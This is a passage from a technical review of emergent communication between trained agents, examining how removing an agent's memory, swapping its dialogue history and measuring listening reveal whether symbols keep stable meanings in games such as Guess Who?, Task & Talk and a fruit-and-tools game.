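Kågebäck, who initiated the project and co-authored the experiment, draws a narrower conclusion from the same comparison. The thesis presents the comparison as evidence that agents can carry information through a conversation and perform better as a result, apparently the first quantitative evidence of this in deep reinforcement learning. It does not mention homographs when discussing the result.

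### Why the second question changed

Jorge and colleagues tested whether the answer to the first question affected the second in agents trained on CelebA with eight words. They kept the images and the first question the same and changed only the answer. The asker's second question differed between "yes" and "no" in 93% of cases. They take this to show that the agents were having a kind of conversation, in which each adapts to the other, rather than sending independent messages.

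That is a fair description of the asker, since its second question would never have changed if it had ignored the first answer. But an asker can choose its next question based on an earlier answer without any word changing its meaning. Suppose an asker always starts with hair colour, then asks about glasses if the hair is dark and about a hat if it is fair. Its second question changes whenever the first answer does, even though every word keeps the same meaning.

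Even agents with fixed meanings have an incentive to wait for the first answer before choosing the second question. With the eight random but permanent questions described earlier, an asker that waited would win about 99% of its games, compared with about 94% if it had to choose both questions in advance.

The 93% figure is also weak evidence of memory. When the asker picks its second question, it receives the first answer as its current input and also sees the images. A network with no recurrent state could use those two inputs to choose a different word after "yes" than after "no". The figure doesn't measure how well the asker chose, either, because an asker that picked one of the eight words at random for each answer would pick two different words about 88% of the time.

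Jorge and colleagues nevertheless connect the figure to homographs by counting possible conversations. They write that with eight words in each round, the ability to form homographs allows 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of questions. The second question can also depend on the first answer, which raises the number to 8 × 2 × 8 = 128.

The first number is correct only if meanings change. If they were fixed, repeating a question would be useless and the order of two questions wouldn't matter, leaving only 28 useful pairs. The second number also includes the two possible answers to the first question, so it counts the 128 ways a conversation can go up to the second question. A code with fixed meanings allows the same 128. They would be 128 different questions only if the answerer interpreted the second word differently after every combination of first question and first answer. The 93% figure describes only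 what the asker sent, so it can't show whether the answerer did this.

### Counting the replies that change

The case for homographs therefore depends on the answerer, but the two relevant results come from different agents. The agents that scored above the ceiling had two words, while those in the memory test had eight. Blocking memory in the two-word game would have connected the two results. An answerer with no memory can't make A mean one thing in the first round and another in the second, so its team could beat 0.71 only by luck. If agents with memory stayed clearly above that score and agents without it did not, it would be very hard to deny that meanings shift.

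A more direct check would have been to hold the face and the question constant and count how often the answerer's reply changed. Jorge and colleagues don't report this count, though it would have required only 144 replies. Each of the two words, A and B, can open the conversation, follow A or follow B, which makes six situations for each of the 24 faces.

If, for the same face, the answerer said "yes" to A in the first round and "no" to A in the second, the word would have changed its meaning for that face. Comparing the second-round answers to A when the first question was A with those when it was B would show whether the answer depended on the round number or on the earlier question.

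## Training agents without memory to make symbols consistent

Jorge and colleagues blocked the answerer's memory in Guess Who? and compared scores, but did not examine the effect on the code. A year later, Kottur and colleagues also blocked the answerer's memory, in Task & Talk. They wanted a code that people could read, and they worked out what the symbols meant with and without the memory.

The asker in that game has to find out two of an object's three attributes and report them in the right order. "Colour and shape" and "shape and colour" are therefore separate tasks, making six in all. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the 64 objects and kept the rest for testing. They ran three versions of the experiment with different vocabularies, and in the last one they also removed the answerer's memory. In all three, the agents learned to solve every task on the training objects,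 so the versions differed in the codes the agents developed and in their scores on unseen objects.

### Codes with symbols to spare

In the first version, each agent had 64 symbols, enough for the answerer to give each of the 64 objects its own name and ignore the questions. The asker knows the task, so it can pick out the two values it needs from the name. The agents learned a holistic code close to this, in which the questions contributed almost nothing. The answerer spread each name over both rounds, sending 14 and then 31 for a red, filled triangle, or 40 and then 1. There are 4,096 such pairs, so one object can have dozens of names.

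In the second version, the asker had three symbols and the answerer had twelve, enough for one question per attribute and one answer per value, but the agents did not use them that way. The asker's first question named both attributes at once, in either order: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. Its second question followed no consistent pattern. By then the answerer knew which attributes mattered, and it had two answers to identify one of 16 combinations of values.

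Kottur and colleagues call the answerer's solution set partitioning. The first answer narrows the 16 combinations to a group and the second picks one from that group, but the members of a group don't need to have anything in common. Suppose 1 and then 2 means a red square, 1 and then 3 a blue circle, and 4 and then 2 a green star. The 2 picks out a red square after a 1 and a green star after a 4, so it doesn't stand for any colour or shape. The answerer also used the same symbols for different attributes in different tasks.

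Kottur and colleagues describe the problem as a symbol meaning different things in different rounds, which would be turn-dependence. Set partitioning makes the code even harder to read because the second answer is history-dependent: it depends on the first question and the first answer. A reader would need a dictionary with at least 48 entries, one for every combination of values in every pair of attributes.

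### One question for each attribute

For the third version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary from twelve symbols to four and reset its recurrent state in every round. The answerer could then use only the object and the current question.

This time the asker used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. When the object was a red, filled square and the task was shape and colour, it sent Y and received 2 for "square", then sent X and received 4 for "red". When the task was colour and shape, it still asked about shape first, then rearranged the values in its final report.

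Even in this code, the meaning of an answer depends on its context:

| Answer | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | triangle |
| 2 | purple | square |
| 3 | green | circle |
| 4 | red | star |

After Z, the same four symbols name styles, so 3 means dashed and 4 means solid. A dictionary with a single entry for 1 would be useless because the symbol, like "yes", means something only together with the question just asked. The meaning of each question-and-answer pair did become stable. X with 1 means blue in either round, whatever came before, and a dictionary of twelve such pairs covers the whole language.

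An answerer without memory can't vary its reply with the history, so a(x, q, h) = a(x, q) holds even for a network that has learned nothing. The stability of the questions therefore follows from the design and isn't a finding about the agents. But the lack of memory doesn't explain why each question was about exactly one attribute, because a stable question could still be about a mixture of colour and style.

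The agents could hardly succeed without using their symbols consistently. The task of finding colour and shape has 16 possible results, and two answers of four symbols each make exactly 16 combinations. To succeed every time, the agents must use each combination for one result, so neither answer can vary with style. The asker must also send two different questions, because an answerer without memory gives the same reply to a repeated one. A pair of questions whose answers name colour and shape can't also be used to find colour and style, so each pair of attributes needs its own pair of questions. Three questions make exactly three pairs, and each question belongs to two of them. If question X helps to find both colour and shape and colour and style, the reply to X can't vary with style or with shape, so it can only name the colour.

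The conclusion is the same if the asker waits for the first answer before choosing the second question, though the argument is longer. It applies to codes that work for all 64 objects, but the agents trained on only about 51, which loosens the constraint slightly.

If the answerer had kept its memory, it could have used set partitioning instead, with the same four symbols. After a first question that names two attributes, there are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to match the 16 results to the 16 combinations of answers. Only 1,152 of them have one answer that always names the first attribute and another that always names the second. All of these codes earn the same reward, although training does not choose among them at random.

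Kottur and colleagues also tracked when the meanings in the third version settled. They drew a tree of the 144 possible conversations for a task and checked, at intervals during training, which branch each case ended up on. In a compositional code, all blue triangles follow the same branch when the task is to identify shape and colour, whatever their style. The asker's first question settled by about the 20th round of training for every task except style and colour, where it took until around the 170th. Most of the meanings settled within about 25 rounds, and accuracy rose from 40% to 80% over the same period.

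### Scores on unseen objects

| Symbols (asker, answerer) | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3, 12 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3, 4 | removed | 74.4% | 94.9% |

An asker that guessed at random among the values of the right attributes would get both values right 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time. The agents got about 53%, 63% and 85% of single values right in the three versions, so the differences are smaller than when counting whole tasks.

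The scores in the third column match 20, 30 and 58 successes out of 78, the number of cases that six tasks on 13 unseen objects would give. This test is small, and Kottur and colleagues report a single score for each version without showing how much it varies between training runs.

The failures in the third version came mostly from the answerer. The asker sent the right questions, and in the examples Kottur and colleagues show, the wrong value was of the right kind, such as one colour in place of another. They suspect that the part of the answerer's network that takes in the object had not generalised to new combinations of attributes. Accuracy on new objects therefore doesn't measure whether symbols keep their meanings during a conversation, because an agent can respond to a question in the same way whatever came before it in the conversation and still get a quarter of its tasks wrong.

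The test score is not a clean measure of compositionality either. Kottur and colleagues attribute the second version's poor score to set partitioning, which they say fails on new combinations of values. But they held out whole objects, and each task asks about only two of the three attributes. If the filled red triangle is missing from training, the agents have almost certainly seen a red triangle in one of the other three styles, and an answerer with a pair of symbols for red triangles in general could describe the missing one perfectly. With 13 objects held out at random, there is only about a 5% chance that even one combination of two values is missing from training altogether. A set-partitioning code that ignored the third attribute, as it should, could therefore have scored close to 100%. The low score suggests that the answerer's replies also varied with that attribute.

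### Separating memory from vocabulary

Kottur and colleagues changed two things between the second version and the third, so we can't tell from their scores which change mattered. The counting argument suggests that the agents needed both. An answerer with four symbols and a memory can use set partitioning, and an answerer with 64 symbols and no memory can answer any question by naming the whole object.

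Two later experiments on the same game help to separate the effects of these changes. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Kottur co-wrote, used an answerer without memory throughout and varied the vocabulary, training ten teams for each setting. With three question symbols and four answer symbols, the teams averaged 45.6% on unseen objects. With 16 symbols for each agent they averaged 26.4%, and with 64 they averaged 22.6%, no better than the 25.6% that Kottur and colleagues got with 64 symbols and a memory. Removing the memory therefore appears not to have helped when symbols were plentiful. Liang and colleagues also had teams compete, with a larger penalty for failing when the rival team succeeded and a chance to overhear its conversations. Competing teams scored higher, but their scores still fell from 77.2% with the small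 vocabulary to 47.5% with 64 symbols.

These results also cast doubt on the original 74.4%. Liang and colleagues used the same vocabularies and the same kind of answerer, but their average was almost 30 points lower. The standard deviation across their ten teams was 18.9 points, so 74.4% is about one and a half standard deviations above their average. The comparison is a little unfair, because their teams averaged only 88.5% in training, while Kottur and colleagues' agents had mastered the training objects. Even so, the 38.5% from the second version is well within the range of scores for teams without memory, so one run of each version is not enough to rank the two.

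Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, tested an answerer with a memory and only four symbols, a combination neither of the other groups tried. They tested all four combinations of vocabulary size and memory. The agents had either three question symbols and four answer symbols or 64 of each, and the answerer either kept its memory or lost it between rounds.

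They also used a harder test, in which training included no red triangles, filled stars or blue dotted objects, so agents could not learn a single word for "red triangle". Accuracy was roughly 20 points lower than on new objects whose pairs of values the agents had already seen in training. Each result is an average of 16 runs, with four random starts on each of four divisions of the data.

Cogswell and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when new agents have to learn an existing language. They trained either one pair of agents or a population of five askers and five answerers, and from time to time they wiped an agent's weights so it had to start again. The new agent has an incentive to adopt the code its partners already use, and a code with separate words for separate attributes should be easier to learn. Resetting agents raised accuracy from 16% to 59% in the best configuration.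 It made little difference whether they replaced the oldest agents, the weakest or a random choice. Replacing all the agents at once worked less well, so the gain did not come just from more chances at a lucky start.

Cogswell and colleagues checked whether newcomers had learned the old code by comparing how different answerers in a population described the same object to the same asker. The answerers used more similar symbols in populations with replacement than in those without it.

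Removing memory had a smaller effect than replacing agents, and the direction of the effect depended on vocabulary size. Where the difference was statistically significant, removing memory helped agents with few symbols and hurt agents with 64. The benefit appeared mainly in runs with replacement, and only one way of choosing which agents to replace reproduced Kottur and colleagues' full ranking of the settings with clear gaps between them all. Cogswell and colleagues conclude that the relationship between memory and compositionality is unclear.

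These results roughly match what the counting argument predicts. Removing the answerer's memory rules out set partitioning, but this helps only if the vocabulary is too small for the answerer to name whole objects. The reason removing memory does harm with 64 symbols is less clear. One possible reason is that an answerer without memory has to fit a whole description into its reply to a single question, instead of spreading it over two rounds.

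### Other limits on memory

A consistent code had already appeared in an earlier version of the game, without any change to the answerer's memory. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) used the same 64 objects and six tasks, with three question symbols and four answer symbols. Its agents were tables of the estimated reward for each symbol in each situation, rather than neural networks. The asker learned to send X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer replied with symbols whose meanings depended on the question. After X, for instance, 1 meant purple and 4 meant red.

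Das and colleagues chose the small vocabulary after pilot experiments in which an answerer with 64 or more symbols ignored the questions and named the whole object with one symbol. With four symbols and two rounds, the answerer can give only 16 different pairs of replies for 64 objects, so it has to use the questions to determine which information the asker needs.

According to Kottur and colleagues, the earlier agents became consistent because the asker knew the task during the conversation but not when it made its final guess. The questions and answers then had to show which attributes the values belonged to and in which order to report them. Kottur and colleagues find it unnatural for an agent to forget its task between the conversation and the guess.

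This restriction does not rule out set partitioning. The asker could use its first question to name the two attributes and its second to give their order, and the answerer could then use the same unreadable pairs of symbols as before. The agents still arrived at the readable code, so the answerer does not have to forget for symbols to be consistent. The evidence for this code is weaker than for later ones, because it consists of a description of the symbols and a few sample conversations. The agents were not tested on unseen objects, and tabular agents could have passed such a test only by luck.

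Some agents need a memory to have a stable code. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of the language model GPT-5.4-mini play a one-message game about eight objects. The models' weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned about the code had to come from a record of past games. All the agents could see their last 20 games, and some also had a private notebook, which they rewrote after each game. With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks chose the right object 87% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agents without notebooks did best with a moderate number of possible messages and got worse as the number grew further. In Task & Talk, the trained weights hold the code and the recurrent state holds only the current conversation, so Kottur and colleagues could erase the state without erasing the code.

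### Senders that never had a memory

In the mammal game, Evtimova and colleagues paired a sender without memory with a receiver that had memory. In their standard setup, each message was a string of 32 bits, which allows more than four billion different questions, so the receiver could send a different one at every turn. Each question would then be stable by the strict definition, but a dictionary might need a new entry for nearly every stage of every conversation. Removing one agent's memory simplifies a code much more when the other agent has three questions to choose from than when it has billions.

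Evtimova and colleagues measured the entropy of the messages at each turn of a conversation. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many possible messages and low when it strongly favours a few. The receiver's entropy fell from turn to turn and the sender's rose. They conjecture that the receiver has fewer useful questions left as it narrows down the possibilities, and that the sender becomes less certain of its replies because those questions are more specific and harder to answer. For example, it is harder to describe the shape of an animal's fin than to say that the animal lives in water.

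For the receiver, this would only be adaptive choice. The rise in the sender's entropy is harder to interpret. Within one conversation, the photograph stays the same and the sender has no memory, so only the receiver's messages can raise its entropy, as the conjecture requires. Across conversations, the rise could also come from the choice of photographs, because conversations were longer for mammals that a separate image classifier recognised less well, with a correlation of −0.81 between the classifier's score and the average length. Unless the averages compare conversations of equal length, the later turns contain more of the difficult photographs, and the sender's entropy could rise even if no question became more specific.

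*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* uses the same design with a sender that hears a sound and a receiver that chooses the matching image. For comparison, some receivers chose among sounds. The sender used similar messages for different examples of the same class, such as hearts or circles. The receiver's messages varied more, because they also depended on the other images it had to choose from. The two agents' messages for the same class were almost uncorrelated, so a dictionary of one agent's messages would not have helped interpret the other's.

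The researchers flipped some of the bits in ten-bit messages to see what each one meant. In messages about hearts, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 cut the receiver's accuracy to about 16%, no better than guessing among six classes. Yet that bit was normally 0 for the other classes too, so a 0 there could not mean "heart". The researchers conclude that a bit's role depends on the bits around it. That may be right, but this example is weak evidence for it. If the last bit is nearly always 0, changing it produces a message the receiver has rarely or never seen, and the receiver might fail on an unfamiliar message whatever the bit meant. Bits that regularly take both values would make a better test, but flipping those had little effect.

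These tests allowed only one exchange because the first message already carried enough information for high accuracy. Any dependence they reveal is therefore within a message, not between turns, and the sender's lack of memory does not prevent it.

A further experiment in the same study shows how a sender without memory can still adapt to a conversation. The researchers took a sender that had learned to communicate with an image receiver and paired it with a receiver that had learned to choose among sounds. Accuracy was 9% at first and rose to 53% after two rounds of further training. After 15 rounds, it was 75% with the new partner and 78% with the old one. With the new partner, accuracy jumped right after the first exchange. The researchers suggest that the sender recognised its partner from the partner's first message and changed its code to suit. It could do this without memory as long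 as the two receivers sent recognisably different messages at each turn.

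## What removing memory shows, and which tests show more

Jorge et al. and Kottur et al. both removed an answerer's memory. When agents do worse without memory in experiments like these, the meanings of their symbols may have depended on the history, but there are other possible reasons. Other tests are better at telling these reasons apart.

### From a lower score to a changed meaning

After two questions, an answerer's recurrent state is

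h₂ = f(x, m₂, f(x, m₁, h₀))

After two questions, the answerer's state is f(x, m₂, f(x, m₁, h₀)), where x is its private input, m₁ and m₂ are the questions, and h₀ is its initial state. State ablation replaces the inner part, f(x, m₁, h₀), with zeros or another fixed vector. If that vector is h₀, the result is f(x, m₂, h₀), the state the answerer would have reached if the second question had come first. The answerer then processes every question as if it were the first.

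Removing the answerer's memory erases the first question and everything else its inner state held, including which round it is in and possibly its own earlier reply. Jorge and colleagues made sure the reply was lost by also blanking a separate input that carried the answerer's previous action. If a network receives the object x only at the start, removing memory erases the object too, and the answerer would fail however stable its symbols were.

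Memory can also hold plans. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) describes language models that keep a scratchpad while they work together in a simulated world. Removing the scratchpad showed that Gemini benefited from it more than Gemma did. Gemini sometimes used it to list its next moves by turn number, such as handing wood to a partner on turn 11. Gemma mostly wrote one-line summaries of facts that it could often read again in its next observation. An agent that loses its list of moves may do worse even if it understands every message as well as before.

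Removing memory can also make a network fail because its input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues warn that if a researcher sets all messages to zero after training, the agents may fail because they have never received such an input, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Resetting a recurrent state to h₀ can cause the same problem. Every conversation starts from h₀, but h₀ may never have occurred with the current question. In the fixed code described earlier, the asker always sends A and then B. After a reset, the answerer receives B as if it were an opening question, which may never have happened in training. A trained network could get this wrong even though B has only ever had one meaning.

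Lowe and colleagues recommend training separate agents from scratch in each condition when comparing rewards with and without a channel. Doing the same for memory avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new agents may, as in Guess Who?, invent a different code. Their score measures how well agents can learn the task without memory, not what the first pair's symbols meant.

An unchanged score is not conclusive either. *DPBench* (2026) tested whether memory helped five language-model agents that compete for shared resources and can block each other. Without memory, they deadlocked in 90% of runs. With a record of the last three steps, they deadlocked in 85% of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 64% to 95%). An experiment this small could miss a large benefit, and the paper explicitly does not claim that memory cannot help.

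### Three codes under three tests

The fixed, turn and back-pointing codes defined earlier all identify one of four images perfectly, so they make a good trial for any test of memory. Suppose that each answerer follows its code perfectly, even in situations it has never met. A researcher could then do three things:

- zero the trained answerer's state before the second question;
- keep its memory but change the first question in it;
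- train new agents whose answerer never has a memory.

| Code | Score after zeroing | Second answers that change when the remembered question changes | Best score after retraining without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | none | 100% |
| Turn | 50% | none | 100% |
| Back-pointing | 75% | half | 100% |

The fixed code needs no memory. Under the turn code, when the asker sends A twice, the answers should be the feature x₁ and then x₂. If the answerer's state is zeroed, it treats the second A as an opening question and reports x₁ again. The asker still gets the right image if the two features have the same value, as they do in two of the four images.

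Under the back-pointing code, there are two types of game. When the asker sends A twice, zeroing the memory has the same effect as in the turn code, and the agents succeed half the time. When the asker sends B and then A, the A means x₁, just as an opening A does, so the answerer gives the right reply by accident and the agents always succeed. The average success rate is 75%.

Zeroing therefore does less damage to the back-pointing code, even though that code is the only one of the three in which a meaning depends on what the asker said earlier. The size of a drop doesn't reliably show which kind of context-dependence a code has, because the drop also depends on how often the opening meaning happens to give the right answer.

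Retraining agents without memory doesn't show which kind of code the first agents used, because the new ones can reach 100% by inventing the fixed code in either case. They may also fall short because they had trouble learning, as some of the agents in Task & Talk probably did. A lower score after retraining is informative when no code without memory could do better, as with the 0.71 ceiling in Guess Who? with two words.

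### Changing only the history

The middle test in the table is a history swap. It gives the answerer the same image and the same current question, but a different first question. In the formula, m₁′ takes the place of m₁:

f(x, m₂, f(x, m₁′, h₀))

The inner state still comes from the network itself, after one round with the same image. Unlike ablation, this preserves the answerer's information about which round it is in and the time it has had to process the image.

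Under the turn code, A means x₂ in the second round whichever question came first, so swapping the remembered question changes no answers. Under the back-pointing code, replacing a remembered A with B changes the meaning of the second question from x₂ to x₁, which changes the answer for the two images whose features have different values. A history swap therefore detects history-dependence but not turn-dependence. To detect turn-dependence, the researcher can compare answers to the same question about the same image in different rounds.

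Because the swap changes the question, it also changes the answerer's first reply for some images. To separate the effects of the question and the reply, a researcher can change the question but feed the old reply back into the network, if the network takes its own replies as input. If the answerer draws its replies at random, some will differ even when nothing has changed. Running each conversation twice with the same history measures how often this happens and gives a baseline.

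Swaps can produce unfamiliar inputs too. Under the turn code, swapping the first question creates a conversation the agents never have on their own. The perfect answerer in the table handles it correctly, but a trained network may not. The back-pointing code doesn't have this problem, since its asker sends both A, A and B, A. With a larger vocabulary, a researcher can usually restrict the swaps to openings the agents already use. If answers still change, unfamiliarity probably isn't the reason.

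A history swap also measures different things depending on which agent receives it. The 93% figure that Jorge and colleagues reported came from swapping the asker's history, so it measured how the asker adapts its choice of question. Swapping an answerer's history tests whether the meaning of a symbol depends on context, because an answerer only has to reply to the current question.

Even with an answerer, these tests can miss that it ignores the questions. Suppose it always reports x₁ and then x₂. Zeroing its state cuts the score to 50%, and swapping the first question changes nothing, just as with the turn code. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to keep the history and change the current question, which changes half of the second answers under the turn code and none of them with the answerer that ignores questions.

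### Whether anyone is listening

Trained agents can ignore messages too. Lowe and colleagues found positive signalling without positive listening, meaning that the messages predicted the sender's next action but hardly affected the other agent.

To rule out any hidden use of the messages, they trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The messages the senders produced still predicted the senders' actions about as well as before. With two actions to choose from, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198, compared with 0.202 in the normal game. Because the other agent never received these messages, they cannot have developed because they helped either agent.

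This happened because the network used the same layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions. The part that produces messages receives their output, so its messages end up related to the action even if that part is never trained. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The pattern was the same when agents could remember the last five rounds. The messages were also of little use to the receivers, which could see both agents' payoffs and predict the other's action about as well from those alone.

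A dictionary of these messages would have passed many checks. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that context-independence scores, which are high when each concept has its own symbol, also measure only positive signalling.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. In each test game, they give the receiver every possible message in turn and calculate how much its action depends on which one it receives. In the smallest game, a message with no effect would get the minimum score, 1.386. The average was 1.408, and 89% of test games scored within 2% of the minimum. In the largest game, 99.9% did.

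Positive listening requires only that one message change an agent's behaviour in some way, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand". An answerer could pass this test and still interpret the same symbol differently after every dialogue history.

### The fruit and the tools

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) combined a test of listening with the removal of memory. In their game, one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and they have to pick the better tool for that fruit. They alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn an agent either sends one of ten symbols or chooses a tool, which ends the game. Both receive a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

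Each object is a list of properties, such as having a pit or a blade, and comes from one of 31 kinds of fruit or 16 kinds of tool. Which tool is better depends on the fruit and on the alternative. For a peach, an axe is worse than a spoon but better than a hammer. Some tools are more useful than others on average, so an agent that ignores its partner can still do much better than chance. The agents swap roles at random from game to game, and either role can start.

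In the condition without memory, the fixed vector that both agents start each game with replaces their previous states at every turn. In the condition without communication, a fixed dummy symbol replaces every message. The agents apparently trained under these restrictions, since Bouchacourt and Baroni describe the strategies the agents learned in each condition.

To measure listening, they calculate the Message Effect. Suppose agent A sends m, and let z be what agent B does next, meaning both its decision to stop or continue and the symbol it sends. The Message Effect compares B's behaviour after m with its average behaviour over all the symbols that A could have sent:

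ME = Σ p(z | m) · log [ p(z | m) / p̃(z) ]

p̃(z) = Σ p(z | m′) · p̃(m′)

The first sum is over the things B could do, and the second is over the possible symbols m′. B's private input and previous state stay the same, so any difference between the two distributions comes from the symbol. If B would act the same way after any symbol, the distributions match and the Message Effect is zero.

The weights p̃(m′) are equal for all symbols, however often A uses them. This is the main difference from Lowe and colleagues' measure, which weights each message by the probability that the sender would choose it. Suppose A says u 99% of the time and v otherwise, and B always repeats what it hears. B depends completely on A, but the weighted measure gives only about 0.06 because A is predictable. With equal weights, the Message Effect of u is log 2, or about 0.69.

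However, the test can give B symbols that A would never send in that situation, and B may react to them arbitrarily. This seems to have been a small problem here, since agents that had only received the dummy symbol scored no more than about 0.13 when given others.

### What memory changed in the fruit game

| | No messages, no memory | No messages, memory | Messages, no memory | Messages, memory |
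|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool chosen | 84.8% | 88.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Games with two-way influence | 1.4% | 3.8% | 88% | 78% |
| Message Effect, fruit to tool player | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Message Effect, tool to fruit player | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Turns before the final choice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

These are averages over the training runs that passed 85% accuracy on a separate set of fruits. A game has two-way influence if each agent sends at least one message with a Message Effect above 0.1.

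Lower accuracy without memory does not by itself show that symbols' meanings depend on context. Removing memory from the agents without messages cuts their accuracy from 88.5% to 84.8%, although they have no symbols. They lose a way to communicate through timing. In one strategy that Bouchacourt and Baroni found, the tool player continues on a certain turn if its first tool has a round end. The fruit player learns something about the tools from seeing that the game has not ended, and it either chooses or waits for more information. This works only if both agents know which turn it is. Without memory, the fruit player always passes, and the tool player picks whichever tool is more useful on average.

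Agents that could exchange messages also used timing when they had memory. Bouchacourt and Baroni think this is why their messages had less influence than those of agents without memory. Memory also seems to have helped them keep track of turns. Without it, the player who moves second influences the first more than the first influences the second, partly because of the dummy symbol that opens the game. With memory, this difference disappears, perhaps because a player can recognise the opening turn from its own state and no longer needs the dummy symbol.

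Once the agents could send messages, memory hardly mattered for accuracy. The difference between 96.9% and 97.4% is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. On fruits the agents had never encountered, the scores were 94.5% and 95.3%. The fall in two-way influence from 88% to 78% is more reliable, at almost three standard errors. Shorter conversations can't explain it, because agents with memory talked for longer and had more chances to influence each other.

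The size of the fall from 5.0 to 3.0 is harder to interpret. With ten equally weighted symbols, the Message Effect cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3, because the symbol that A really sent is one of the ten in the average. Both figures are well above that, probably because the researchers estimated the average from ten random draws, which will miss the real symbol about 35% of the time. When they miss it and B is very sure of what to do, the estimate can become enormous. The figures still show that messages mattered in both conditions, but part of the fall may have occurred because agents with memory were less certain of their next move, not because they listened less.

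### Does dialogue require forgetting?

In earlier experiments, including those of Kottur and colleagues and Evtimova and colleagues, at least one agent had no memory. This left the impression that agents might need that handicap to hold a useful conversation. Bouchacourt and Baroni responded that such agents would be a bad model of language, which surely didn't develop as a substitute for memory in people who had none.

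Their results answer that worry, since agents with memory on both sides still influenced each other in 78% of games, and messages raised their accuracy from 88.5% to 97.4%. But Kottur and colleagues removed memory to make symbols consistent, not to make communication possible, and the fruit game does not test for consistency. The Message Effect is calculated by changing the symbol while holding B's state constant, then averaging over turns. A symbol that means "has a pit" on one turn and "is crunchy" on the next could score highly on both turns.

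Decoding the conversations leaves the same question open. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained separate networks to guess the fruit and each tool from the messages in successful games between agents with memory. The networks identified the fruit in 37% of games and the two tools in 31% and 24%. Guessing only from how common each object was would have been right in 6% to 9%. Each player's messages mostly carried information about its own objects. The fruit player's messages also carried some information about the tools, perhaps because they were replies to the tool player or because certain fruits and tools went together in successful games.

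The decoding network read each conversation in order, so it could have learned a different meaning for each symbol on each turn, or after each earlier message. A more revealing test would compare decoders trained on the symbols without their order, on the symbols with their turn numbers, and on the whole conversation. If turn numbers improved the guesses, that would suggest that a symbol's meaning depends on the turn. A further gain from the whole conversation would be weaker evidence that meaning depends on earlier messages, since several symbols with stable meanings can also identify an object better together than any one of them can alone.

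In the experiment, meanings did depend on who was speaking. When the researchers replaced one agent with a copy of its partner, accuracy fell to 67%, well below the 84.8% of agents that had neither messages nor memory. Decoders trained on games in which agent A had the fruit were also poor at reading games in which agent B had it, doing little better than guesses based on how common each object was. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but used a different one itself, even though both had practised both roles. A dictionary that pooled their messages would have mixed the two codes, which could look like context-dependence.

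A history swap would need some care in this game. After a different conversation, the tool player has different information about the fruit and should often choose a different tool, even if every symbol is stable. A better test looks at how far the latest symbol moves the decision. Suppose the tool player is deciding between two possible states of the fruit, z₁ and z₂. For a player that combines information correctly, Bayes' rule gives

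log [p(z₁ | s, h) / p(z₂ | s, h)] = log [p(z₁ | h) / p(z₂ | h)] + log [p(s | z₁, h) / p(s | z₂, h)]

The last term is what the symbol s contributes. If s separates the two states in the same way after every history, it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever their starting value. A researcher could therefore test several symbols after each of several histories and check whether each symbol's shift stays the same. Real networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so small differences would be weak evidence of a change in meaning, but a symbol that favours z₁ after one history and z₂ after another would be hard to explain without one.

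### Agents that read a transcript

Many newer agents are transformers, which have no recurrent state to erase. At every turn, they read the transcript of the conversation using attention, which gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. A researcher can remove a turn by masking it, which means setting its scores to minus infinity so that its weights become zero.

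The mask has to apply to every later position in every layer. Otherwise, the network can recover the missing turn from later ones, whose internal vectors already contain some of its information. If the network numbers positions from the start of the transcript, masking a turn leaves those numbers unchanged and keeps a clue to how long the conversation has lasted, whereas deleting the turn removes that clue. Replacing the turn with another of the same length, which is equivalent to a history swap, keeps the clue in any transformer.

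Researchers have long used such changes to test whether language models use what came earlier. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) made ten kinds of change to human conversations, such as removing or reordering utterances and shuffling words. Trained recurrent networks and transformers were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain this result, because it could make a model look more dependent on the history than it is, but probably not less.

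*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) takes the other approach and trains models on altered text as well as testing them on it. Extra context helps a model predict the next word, and the paper measures the fraction of that improvement lost when the extra context is altered. A value of 0 means the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means it removed everything useful. This measures what a model can learn to extract from altered text, so it has the same limitation as retraining agents without memory.

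Replacing a message can reveal effects that removing it hides. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied language-model agents that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 1 point lower with the messages than without them. A test that only removed messages would have suggested that they barely mattered. But a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the correct message was 5.2 points better than that one. Receiving a message therefore hurt accuracy, but the correct content made up for most of the loss. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the estimated effects of receiving a message and of its content both had the opposite sign.

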